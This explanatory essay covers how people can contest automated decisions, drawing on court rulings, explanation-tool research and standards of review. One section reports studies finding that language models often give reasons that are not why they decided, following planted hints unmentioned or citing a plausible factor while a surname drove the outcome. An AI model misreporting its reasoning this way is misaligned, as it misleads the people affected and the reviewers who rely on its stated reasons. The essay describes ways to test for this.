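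The rule that stopped Homeland Security from defending the end of DACA with new reasons comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about shares. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, openly and at a fair price, while the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC let all the other preferred shares convert into stock in the new company, but for these it offered the managers only what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court checked those earlier rulings and found that they did not forbid what the managers had done.

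The SEC then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations had shown how much power managers have while one is under way, and that this justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. An appeal court can affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would only produce the same judgment. But Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, and a court could not make that judgment on its behalf. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and argues that distrust of agencies' lawyers does not fully explain why courts treat agencies more strictly.

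The managers' victory didn't last. The SEC reconsidered, refused them again, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court let the new refusal stand.

A reviewer in the invented city who can work out an applicant's income can reach the right result without the *Chenery* rule, but under the rule the applicant also learns what she has to answer. Following the rule takes little effort. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1943 that reasons could take any form, as long as the record disclosed the grounds for the order and those grounds could support it.

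### Describing a decision and justifying it

A reason can be accurate and still not justify the decision. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and explains that it took the applicant's age into account. That describes how the bank decided. To justify the decision under anti-discrimination law, the bank would have to point to a rule that makes age relevant, for example that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire. The applicant could then check whether the rule exists and whether the bank applied it correctly.

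The invented city could word its refusal in at least three ways.

| What the city writes | What the woman can do |
|---|---|
| "Your income is above the limit." | Insist that it isn't |
| "We recorded an income of 2,900 for February. The limit is 2,500." | See that the figure is 500 too high and look for the cause herself |
| "We recorded 2,900 for February because we counted a 500 payment from your insurer as regular income. The limit on regular monthly income is 2,500." | Show that the insurer paid only once |

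The third version takes the city almost no extra work, because the log already contains every figure in it. This version also links the figures to the rule. An adviser at a tenants' group who sees two such letters will realise that the software counts lump sums as regular income, and can raise the problem on behalf of everyone affected.

Dignum and colleagues list the types of argument a challenger might make, including that the decision is unfair, that the facts are wrong, that similar people got a different answer, or that the organisation misapplied its own rule. The woman's argument fits what they call a misplaced "counts-as", as when a lender counts someone's adult children as dependants. They model a challenge as an exchange in which each side disputes the other's latest claim until one of them has no stronger argument left. Every claim rests on further claims, and eventually on facts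 such as the date on an identity card. The first letter gives only the topmost claim, so the woman has to use her first appeal to find out what the dispute is about.

### A phone contract in Vienna

European law gives people a right to more than the first letter. In the European Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

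An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, because otherwise CK could not tell whether the explanation was true.

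The European Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest an automated decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that Austria could not generally deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

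The most useful words in the ruling are "actually applied". If the score CK received was not the one that lost her the contract, the agency has to explain the difference. But the court did not endorse the expert's list of other people's scores, so most people will have to rely on a regulator or judge to check that an explanation is true.

The court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to see one's data, which comes from a different part of the same article. Pasquale's *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025) treats them as two separate groups of rights for the same reason. If someone at the invented city had typed 5,000 instead of 500, the woman could find the mistake from a copy of her data. If the code wrongly counts every deposit, her data is accurate, and she needs to know how the city used it. In an EU country, she could probably demand the explanation even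 if a law authorised the automated decision. She would then, oddly, have a clearer right to an explanation than to contest the decision, since Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions authorised by law.

### What explanation tools can show

Computer scientists have built many tools for explaining a model's output, and a deployer may be tempted to paste their explanations into its letters. Feature attributions estimate how much each input pushed the result up or down. LIME, a popular example, varies the inputs slightly many times and fits a straight-line formula to the model's outputs. Anchors looks for a small set of facts that almost always produces the same result even if the other facts change. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the result to change.

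None of these would help the woman much. The income module adds her deposits of 1,200, 500 and 1,200, so an attribution would assign 41 percent of the total to each salary payment and 17 percent to the insurance payment, making the one deposit that the city got wrong look the least important. A counterfactual might be that she would have qualified if her income had been 400 lower. She could work out from this that the city had recorded 2,900, but not why. A worse counterfactual might be that she would have qualified if her employer had paid her 800 instead of 1,200 on February 6, which is true but could be mistaken for advice to earn less.

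Adding up deposits is easy to check by hand. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look at models that predict something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender approves the loan if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data the lender has about the applicant, p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant repays, and τ is the lowest chance the lender accepts. Ideally the lender would compare τ with p(x), the true chance given the correct data. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the data is wrong (x̃ differs from x) or because the model's estimate is wrong (p̂ differs from p). It can also be wrong when both are right, if a fact that the model doesn't use would change the answer.

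Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanation tools can't establish any of these errors for the person who was refused, even when combined with sound common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone with almost identical finances would have got the loan, and that two such similar people ought to get the same answer. Then one of the answers is wrong, but it might be the other person's, in which case the lender should have refused both. LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances, which sounds absurd and suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, but the refusal could still be correct. Common sense can also mislead, since a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so a reviewer learns little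 from proof of an error near the applicant's case.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is incorrect data. The person needs to see what the deployer recorded, prove the correct value, and have the model run again with it. One recommendation is to give the person "what-if" access, which lets them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

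A person can also contest a decision by presenting evidence that the model ignored. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are as good as the evidence allows, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is a good argument for letting people add evidence, but the student still has to persuade someone that the drafts matter, because no model takes them into account.

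A developer who changes an arbitrary setting, such as the random starting point of training, gets a different model that is about as accurate but may give a different answer for a particular person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If the right answer is to refuse, 40 models are wrong, and if it is to approve, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

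A refusal is not 40 percent likely to be wrong just because 40 of 100 models disagree with it. If refusing was right, the lender's model is one of the 60 that got it right. Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can be enough to overturn a decision, but it seems a better reason for a person to review the case. Finding the disagreement is also expensive, since the lender has to train and check many models. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a deployer that can't support people who contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate those decisions.

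### When a counterfactual helps

The strongest case for counterfactuals is discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. If Behm would have got an interview with a better test result, then his result kept him from getting one. He would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little to do with the job. Where a law forbids employers to consider a characteristic at all, the counterfactual may be enough on its own, as when an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white.

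Huang and Grote ask what evidence is strong enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should reverse the decision, so their views don't really conflict. They also agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. In their example, a bank turns down a mortgage applicant named Aisha because it has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. It would be much easier for the bank to show Aisha her file and ask whether it was correct.

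Counterfactuals are hard to use against discrimination because there are always many, and the deployer chooses which to provide. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that he would have got the job with one more year of experience, and not mention that he would also have got it if he had been white. The standard tools tend to produce the first statement because they search for the smallest change that flips the result. Providing every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Checking every combination takes 7 tests for three protected characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic has only two values.

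Huang and Grote would therefore let the person choose and ask several questions. Behm could ask about the personality test, his race and his age, without having to hear about getting a PhD. Many people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also suggest providing case workers. In one of their examples, a hospital's model rates a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He could easily rebut the prediction, but only if someone told him that his diet had led to it and he knew enough medicine to see why his thalassemia mattered.

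### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write a refusal letter that reads as though an official had thought about the case. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. For an appeal, it matters whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The instructions that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives to models say that reasoning can fail this test by including something that played no part in the answer or by leaving out something that did.

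Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. When it doesn't, it may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning is also frequent in ordinary use, without planted hints, and that it depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites a finding that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the text it shows the user, so a deployer should keep the draft as well as the letter.

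This is a problem for the *Chenery* rule, which assumes that the stated ground is the one the agency acted on. Courts will look behind an agency's reason if there is strong evidence of bad faith, but a language model can give a false reason without anyone having lied. Suppose a landlord's model rejects an applicant and writes that their rental history is too short. The history is short and the landlord does care about that, so a reviewer who checks only the stated reason will confirm the rejection, even if the applicant's surname was the deciding factor. Holding the landlord to the stated reason stops it from inventing new ones later, but that reason may not be why the model rejected the applicant.

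*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut, in which some of the information in the prompt affects the answer directly rather than through the written steps. The steps may look like a complete argument even though the model doesn't depend on them. One sign that a model does depend on its steps is that changing them changes the answer.

A reviewer can test the model's stated reason from outside, even though they usually can't look inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factors the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. This is the method of rerunning a decision with one input changed, applied to the input that the stated reason depends on. If the landlord's model rejects the applicant nearly as often after the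 reviewer changes the application to show ten years of rental history, the rejections depend mostly on something else, and the reviewer should try changing other inputs, such as the surname.

A false reason does little damage when a reviewer can check the result directly, as when eligibility depends on an income limit. It does the most damage where there is no right answer, as when an employer or landlord chooses between acceptable applicants, because the reviewer has little to examine except the stated reason.

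A deployer can sometimes avoid the problem by having the language model do less. If the city's model only labelled each deposit as regular or one-off, and ordinary software added up the regular ones and applied the limit, we could be certain that the recorded labels produced the result. The model might still label a payment for a bad reason, but the applicant could see the label and dispute it. *Lie to Me* notes that a similar approach, which translates the problem into symbols, works for structured tasks but not for open-ended reasoning.

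People and software can both give reasons that aren't their real ones, but software's reasons are easier to test. A reviewer can rerun the same case 100 times with a different surname, often with little effort, which a reviewer couldn't ask an official to do. There is therefore less excuse for taking software's reasons on trust.

### Evidence and outcomes in 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people who contest algorithmic decisions need evidence more than explanations. A loan applicant who is told that her risk score was 0.73 can't check the score, compare herself with other applicants, or see what would have changed it. To see how much difference evidence makes, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas including employment, credit, housing and government benefits. For each, Stewart recorded whether the challengers obtained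 evidence about how the system behaved and whether they succeeded. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

In the 120 finished cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had access to evidence (93 percent) and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. That one success was in California, where public outcry forced the state to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Six of the eight failures where challengers had access were claims against online platforms, which US law shields from most liability for what their users post.

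The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference to whether a challenge succeeded. Among challengers with evidence, 94 percent succeeded after a detailed explanation, 92 percent after a partial one and 94 percent after none. All four challengers with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

Stewart says the gap between 93 and 9 percent almost certainly reflects which cases end up in the data. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing went wrong. Strong cases may also be more likely both to get a disclosure order and to win.

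The coding adds to the problem. Stewart coded every case alone and tested the coding by redoing 50 cases two weeks later, which measures consistency but not whether someone else would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim stayed general. People with a specific claim are likely to do better regardless of access, so the comparison partly measures how good their cases were. The paper's data are also inconsistent. A dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates appears in the text as a failure with access but in the case list as one without, and another table has 13 finished cases without access instead of 11. With so few cases in that group, and 17 more still open, a few changes could shift the rate a lot.

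The study suggests that challengers rarely win in court without evidence, as one would expect, but it doesn't show that giving people evidence would raise their success rate to anywhere near 93 percent. Its finding about explanations shouldn't discourage the invented city from writing a better letter, because a letter that names the 500 payment provides evidence as well as an explanation.

### Letting people submit changed inputs

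Stewart proposes a right to test the software, so that people could see evidence without first having to sue. Within 30 days of a refusal, the person could ask for access to a separate copy of the system, submit up to 50 altered versions of their application, and see how the score changes. The copy would have to be the version that made the decision. If the deployer had not kept it, the reviewer would presume in the person's favour. If an alteration that shouldn't matter changed the score by a large amount, the person could appeal, and the deployer would have to justify the change.

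In Stewart's invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer named Maria a score of 0.42, and she needs 0.60 for an interview. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. An Anglo male name raises it to 0.58, a big change but still not enough. Replacing two older technologies on her CV with two newer ones raises it to 0.69.

Some of these results are better evidence than others. The employer would struggle to explain why the graduation year matters so much, but it might have a good reason to prefer someone who knows the newer technologies. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should not affect the decision, and would leave that question to whoever decides the appeal. Regulators would draw up a standard set of 10 to 15 tests, which the deployer would run on request, so that people who don't know what to ask would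 still learn something.

The main objection is that someone who can test the software can also learn how to game it by changing what they write next time. Stewart replies that 50 queries can't map a complicated model, and that since 1968 testers in the US have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords to detect housing discrimination, without causing much trouble. The housing comparison is not very reassuring, because learning that a landlord discriminates doesn't teach anyone how to fake a good application.

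The query limit gives only partial protection. A person can find a cut-off by repeatedly halving its possible range. If the cut-off is a whole number between 0 and 10,000, this takes 14 queries, so 50 are enough to find three. Ten people working together could find thirty. Stewart recognises the risk from coordinated groups, and would let only licensed representatives run the tests for fraud detection and national security. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit what they learn, and that too many queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information.

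How much this matters depends on what the software measures. The invented city publishes its income limit and gets the deposits from the bank, so an applicant who experiments with different figures learns nothing that would help her cheat. She could mark the 500 as a one-off payment, see the refusal change to an approval, and attach the result to her appeal. A fraud detector, by contrast, stops working once fraudsters know what it looks for. Hiring software falls somewhere in between, although if it rewards people for leaving out their graduation year, that flaw is more serious than the risk of gaming.

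Stewart warns that deployers can cheat too, by making the test copy behave well while the real system goes on discriminating, much as some carmakers' engines ran clean only during emissions tests. Stewart's remedies include unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. Anyone can also check the copy by first submitting their own application unchanged, which should return the same score as the original decision. CK, who was refused for bad credit and then given an explanation that pointed to good credit, would have found the discrepancy with her first query.

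## Deciding how much to defer to the first decision

Once an affected person has found a discrepancy, a reviewer must decide whether it is enough to change the result. Courts do this with standards of review, which differ for questions of law, fact and judgment. Each standard rests on an assumption about what the first decision-maker knew, and that assumption is often wrong when the decision-maker was software.

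### The four standards

In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that American courts traditionally sort trial judges' decisions into questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion. Appeal judges review questions of law de novo, as they did with the meaning of "vessel" in Lozman's case. They review findings of fact for clear error and matters of discretion for "abuse of discretion". Courts apply a fourth standard, substantial evidence, when they review a government agency's findings of fact.

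Clear-error review comes from Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which appeal judges must leave findings of fact alone unless they are clearly erroneous. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) shows how hard this standard is for an appellant to meet. In 1975 the city had eight applicants for the job of recreation director. The only woman was Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. The four men on the hiring committee chose a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education, and the committee's one woman voted for Anderson. After a two-day trial, the judge found that Anderson was better qualified and that the committee had discriminated against her. The court of appeals read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision because both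 readings were plausible. When the evidence permits two views, the trial judge does not commit clear error by choosing one, even if the appeal judges would have chosen the other.

One of the disputed findings depended on whether a remark was a joke. The committee had asked Anderson how her husband felt about the job. The woman on the committee testified that she had also remarked to the man who got the job that his new bride wouldn't mind. The court of appeals thought this showed that the committee had treated the two alike. The trial judge, who had heard her testify, thought the remark was facetious. The Supreme Court deferred to the judge because a transcript doesn't record tone of voice.

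In *Pierce*, tenants had sued the US housing department for refusing to run a program that helped the owners of subsidised flats with rising utility bills and property taxes, and the department agreed to pay $60 million. By statute, it also owed the tenants' legal fees unless its position had been "substantially justified". The trial judge thought it had not, and the Supreme Court reviewed that judgment only for abuse of discretion, because a trial judge may know things that the record doesn't convey, such as whether the government could easily have checked a crucial fact, and because the circumstances vary too much for a general rule. The Court was stricter about the amount. The statute capped fees at $75 an hour unless a "special factor" applied, and the Court held that the judge had abused the trial court's discretion by counting factors common to many lawsuits, such as the novelty of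 the issues.

Substantial-evidence review is the most forgiving of the four in practice. In *Biestek v. Berryhill, Acting Commissioner of Social Security* (2019), a case before the U.S. Supreme Court, Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. The agency had to show that there were enough jobs he could still do. An expert hired by the agency, relying partly on her own surveys, testified that there were 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs in the country. Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys and offered to accept them without her clients' names. The agency's hearing officer did not require her to produce them, and denied benefits for about three and a half years of the period Biestek had claimed. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony. Under this standard, the evidence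 only has to be "more than a mere scintilla", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept.

### Questions that mix law and fact

Many disputes don't fall neatly into one of these categories. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankrupt company needed a creditor who was not an insider to consent to its plan. The company's owner held a $2.76 million claim against it but was an insider. One of the owner's board members sold the claim for $5,000 to a retired surgeon she was dating, who then consented to the plan. U.S. Bank, which the company owed more than $10 million, objected that the surgeon was an insider too.

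The definition of an insider is a question of law, and what the couple did is a question of fact. Whether what they did fits the definition is a "mixed question". Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the standard of review for a mixed question depends on whether answering it takes mainly legal or mainly factual work. The test was whether the buyer and seller had dealt with each other as strangers would. Applying it required close knowledge of the evidence and very little legal analysis, so the appeal judges were right to look only for clear error. Justice Sotomayor added that a different definition of an insider might have called for a different standard.

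The woman in the invented city raises a mixed question when she disputes the 500. It is partly a question of fact, whether her insurer will pay again, and partly a question about the rule, whether a one-off settlement can ever be "regular monthly income." The city needs to answer the question about the rule the same way for everyone. A court would review that question de novo and the factual one for clear error. It would be a mistake for the city to review the facts only for clear error, because its software has not done what a trial judge does.

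### Whether software earns deference

Reviewers defer because the first decision-maker saw or knows something they don't. In Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, the U.S. Supreme Court added that trial judges become expert at finding facts, that repeating their work would use a lot of judicial resources and improve accuracy very little, and that the two sides have already put their effort into the trial.

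None of these reasons for deference applies to the city's income module. The reviewer has the same three deposits the module used, plus whatever the woman sends in. The module only adds up the deposits, which takes no special expertise, and the reviewer can check the sum in a minute. There was also no hearing where the woman could have put effort into her case.

Under clear-error review, the refusal would stand. Her February statement alone doesn't show whether the insurer will pay again, so the evidence permits either view and the module's choice could not be clear error. A reviewer deciding the matter afresh would ask for her March statement.

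The case for deferring to discretion is weaker still. In *Pierce*, the U.S. Supreme Court deferred partly because the question was hard to settle with general rules, but software like the module only applies general rules. Suppose the city's policy lets officials waive the income limit in cases of hardship. If the module refuses everyone above 2,500, the reviewer has no earlier judgment about a waiver to defer to and should consider a waiver for the first time.

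Huq's doubts about human review carry the most weight when a trained model made the first decision, because the model may have learned from several hundred thousand past cases, experience that no official has.

Human decision-makers may also deserve less deference than they get. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, which suggests the judges rely on rules of thumb. But a tree that predicts most of a judge's decisions can still mispredict the few in which the judge noticed something unusual, and appeals are often about unusual cases.

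Most automated decisions rest entirely on documents and data, and it was once unclear whether appeals courts should defer even to a trial judge's findings on such evidence. Justice Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion in Anderson's case, preferring to wait for a dispute that depended on it. *Rule 52* now settles the question for courts by extending deference to findings "based on oral or other evidence". The main remaining reasons to defer on documents are to save effort and to respect the trial, and both are weak when software made the first decision.

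### Deferring on accuracy but not on fairness

Cohen and colleagues would vary the standard of review according to whether people or software are better at the task. Software may be better at narrow questions of accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, so the reviewer should look only for clear error. The reviewer should examine the whole model de novo when the question is whether it is unfair or poorly specified, because people can weigh moral and legal considerations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hospital algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Care for Black patients in the data tended to cost less, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for other patients with the same needs.

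The proposal for X-rays works only when the reviewer has the same information as the software. A radiologist who knows that the patient had surgery last month may recognise a spot as a scar. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests letting people override a rule when the data contains errors or the case has unusual facts, and that institutions may want to decide in advance which types of cases call for more flexible judgment. That would let reviewers use what they know without encouraging them to reread every X-ray.

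Software's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much weight its decisions should get on appeal. In the invented city, the software is right in 85 percent of its refusals but in only 65 percent of those that people appeal (340 of 520). If the city based its standard on the 85 percent figure, reviewers would defer too much. If it uses the 65 percent figure when it writes the standard, the reviewer can look only at the file and doesn't have to infer anything from the fact that someone appealed, an inference Shavell wanted to forbid.

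The fairness half has the right standard but is hard to carry out. A reviewer with one patient's file would see low past costs and a low score, and nothing would look wrong. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many equally ill patients. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias is hard to detect and suggest examining appeals together. A reviewer who suspects it should pass the objection to people who have the data, and meanwhile decide the patient's case without the score.

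Many disputes over benefits fit neither half, because they concern errors such as a mistyped income, which is not a prediction, or the misreading of a rule that may itself be fair. Reviewers can settle these disputes with the most confidence.

### Four objections to a refusal

A refused applicant can object that the data is wrong, that the software misapplied the rule, that the rule is unlawful, or that the model is bad. The table suggests how much weight the reviewer should give the software's answer in each case. The examples are invented.

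| Objection | Example | Weight for the software's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Someone typed 5,000 instead of 500 | None | The bank statement is better evidence than the city's database |
| Misapplied rule | The policy covers regular income, but the module adds every deposit | None | The reviewer can read the policy, and everyone should get the same reading |
| Unlawful rule | The policy counts one-off payments, but the law that created the subsidy excludes them | None | Neither the software nor the office that wrote the policy can change the law |
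| Bad model | A model underestimates a household's risk of eviction | Some for the score, none for the model's design | The model may have learned patterns that the reviewer can't see |

Correcting a wrong input takes the least judgment. The city fixes the figure and runs the software again, and if the result changes, the refusal should be overturned. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a deployer can't easily resist this, because it would have to doubt a model that it trusts for everyone else. If the result stays the same, the refusal stands unless the person has another objection. The woman's objection is of another kind, because the city recorded her 500 correctly.

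Her real objection is that the module misapplied the policy. The city might reply that it wrote the policy and knows what "regular" means. The reviewer should apply that meaning if the city published it before refusing her, but give it no weight if it exists only in the module's code, since the programmer may never have thought about insurance payments.

An unlawful rule is harder to challenge through the city's internal review, because a reviewer who works for the city usually has to follow its policies. The reviewer should still record the objection and tell the person contesting the decision which tribunal or court can hear it.

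The last objection needs a different example. Suppose the city can help only 1,000 households and uses a trained model to rank applicants by their risk of eviction. The reviewer can't know who would lose their home, so they have good reason to accept the ranking given the facts the model had. But the reviewer should correct any wrong facts and add relevant ones the model didn't use, such as an eviction notice that arrived last week.

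The reviewer should also leave the cut-off unchanged, because moving it for one appellant would be unfair to people just below it who didn't appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues describe choosing a cut-off as an ethical decision about how much risk of error to accept. If an applicant thinks the cut-off itself is wrong, abuse-of-discretion review is a sensible model. Someone above the individual reviewer would ask whether the city considered the right things and had a defensible reason, but would not replace the cut-off with one they preferred.

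### What a weak reviewer does to 520 appeals

Deference leaves some errors in place, but it also stops reviewers from adding new ones. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the reviewer is. Of the 520 appeals in the invented city, 180 contest wrong refusals and 340 contest correct ones. The reviewer in the earlier examples reversed 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the correct ones.

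A weaker reviewer who reverses whenever they disagree with the software might reverse 60 percent of the wrong refusals and 40 percent of the right ones. That reviewer would correct 108 errors and create 136, so the city would do better without appeals. If the city told the same reviewer to reverse only when sure, the rates might fall to 40 and 5 percent, and the reviewer would correct 72 errors and create 17.

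The general condition is simple. Let W be the number of wrong refusals that people appeal and R the number of right ones. Let d be the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer detects, and f the share of right refusals that the reviewer falsely reverses. Appeals reduce the number of errors when

W × d > R × f

which is the same as d ÷ f > R ÷ W. In the city, R ÷ W is 340 ÷ 180, or about 1.9. Reversing on disagreement gives 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, which is too low, and reversing only when sure gives 40 ÷ 5 = 8. The condition also explains the bad year in which only 5 percent of wrongly refused people appealed. W was then 30, so R ÷ W was about 11, and even the better reviewer's ratio of 80 ÷ 10 = 8 fell short.

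If a wrong refusal is k times as bad as a wrong grant, the condition becomes k × W × d > R × f. The table shows the total harm from errors for three values of k, counting each wrong grant as 1. The table also includes a city that grants every appeal without reading it.

| How the city handles appeals | Errors corrected | Errors created | Cost, k = 1 | Cost, k = 2 | Cost, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
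| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Weak reviewer, reverses on disagreement | 108 | 136 | 628 | 1,120 | 2,104 |
| Weak reviewer, reverses only when sure | 72 | 17 | 545 | 1,073 | 2,129 |
| Grants every appeal | 180 | 340 | 760 | 1,180 | 2,020 |
| Better reviewer | 144 | 34 | 490 | 946 | 1,858 |

With the weak reviewer, reversing on disagreement is never the best choice, whatever the value of k. Up to a k of about 3, the city should tell this reviewer to reverse only when sure. Above that, it would do better to grant every appeal unread. (It couldn't do this for long, because people over the income limit would soon notice and appeal too, as Schwartz predicted.)

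The looser standard adds 155 reversals, but only 36 of them, or 23 percent, correct a wrong refusal. Among the refusals that this reviewer agreed with, 26 percent were wrong. So when this reviewer disagrees with a refusal but is unsure, the refusal is no more likely to be wrong than when the reviewer agrees with it.

Real reviewers may have better hunches than this, or they may be sure and wrong, in which case a stricter standard wouldn't help much. A city can find out by having reviewers rate how sure they are on test cases whose answers it knows. The better reviewer beats every alternative in the table, so a strict standard is only a partial substitute for a good reviewer.

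### Opening a review and overturning a decision

Each stage of Anderson's case had a different standard. In 1980 the federal agency that handles job discrimination found "reasonable cause" to believe her, which was enough for it to invite the two sides to settle. At trial, she had to show that her account was more likely true than not. When the city appealed, it had to firmly convince the appeals judges that the trial judge had made a mistake.

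An appeal route for automated decisions also needs a low standard for opening a review and a higher one for overturning the decision. Opening a review takes an official some time, while a wrong reversal grants a subsidy to someone who doesn't qualify. The person appealing may also be unable to prove anything at first, since the deployer holds most of the evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that signs of an error in similar cases can start a challenge but can't settle it. A refused borrower could open a review by pointing out the odd finding that asking for a larger loan would have helped. To overturn the refusal, the borrower would need evidence about their own case, such as a payslip that the lender overlooked. The woman in the invented city opens a review by marking the 500 as a one-off payment, and wins if her other statements show that it was.

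The opening standard can improve results even if the reviewer doesn't get any better. Suppose the city's short appeal form goes to full review only if the payments the applicant marked would bring their income under the limit, and that 170 of the 180 wrong refusals get through but only 140 of the 340 right ones. R ÷ W then falls from 1.9 to 0.8, and the weak reviewer who reverses on disagreement now corrects 102 errors and creates only 56.

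### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote divide the burden of proof. The affected person must detect the error in their own decision, while developers and deployers must show that the model as a whole is reliable. This is a reasonable starting point, but it asks too much of a person who can't see the data, and even a reliable model can get an individual case wrong.

It would be better for the person to say what is wrong and supply whatever they can easily get, and for the deployer to produce the record and prove the facts it relied on. The woman would say that her insurer paid only once. The city already gets her deposits from the bank, so it can check the March deposits itself before it insists that the payment is regular.

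This burden means little if almost any evidence can meet it. In Biestek's case, the agency had to prove that there were other jobs he could do, and it did so with numbers that nobody else could check. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, wrote that for all anyone could tell the numbers might have "come out of a hat", and that refusing to supply evidence strongly suggests the conclusion has no support. The U.S. Supreme Court majority agreed that a refusal can count against an expert but wanted judges to decide case by case. It also called handing over the data the best practice.

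A reviewer who asked only for more than a scintilla of evidence would uphold nearly every refusal made by software, because software always produces a number that can serve as evidence. Courts use that standard after an agency has held a hearing where the claimant could question witnesses. People refused by software have usually had no such hearing, so the reviewer should require the deployer to prove its figures in full.

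The burden of proof also settles close cases. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should reverse when the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong refusal is k times as bad as the other error, the reviewer should reverse when the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). When k is 2, that threshold is one in three, which is a good reason to put the burden on the city. The threshold is also consistent with telling a weak reviewer to reverse only when sure, because that reviewer's hunches were right only 23 percent of the time.

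### The case against any deference to an opaque system

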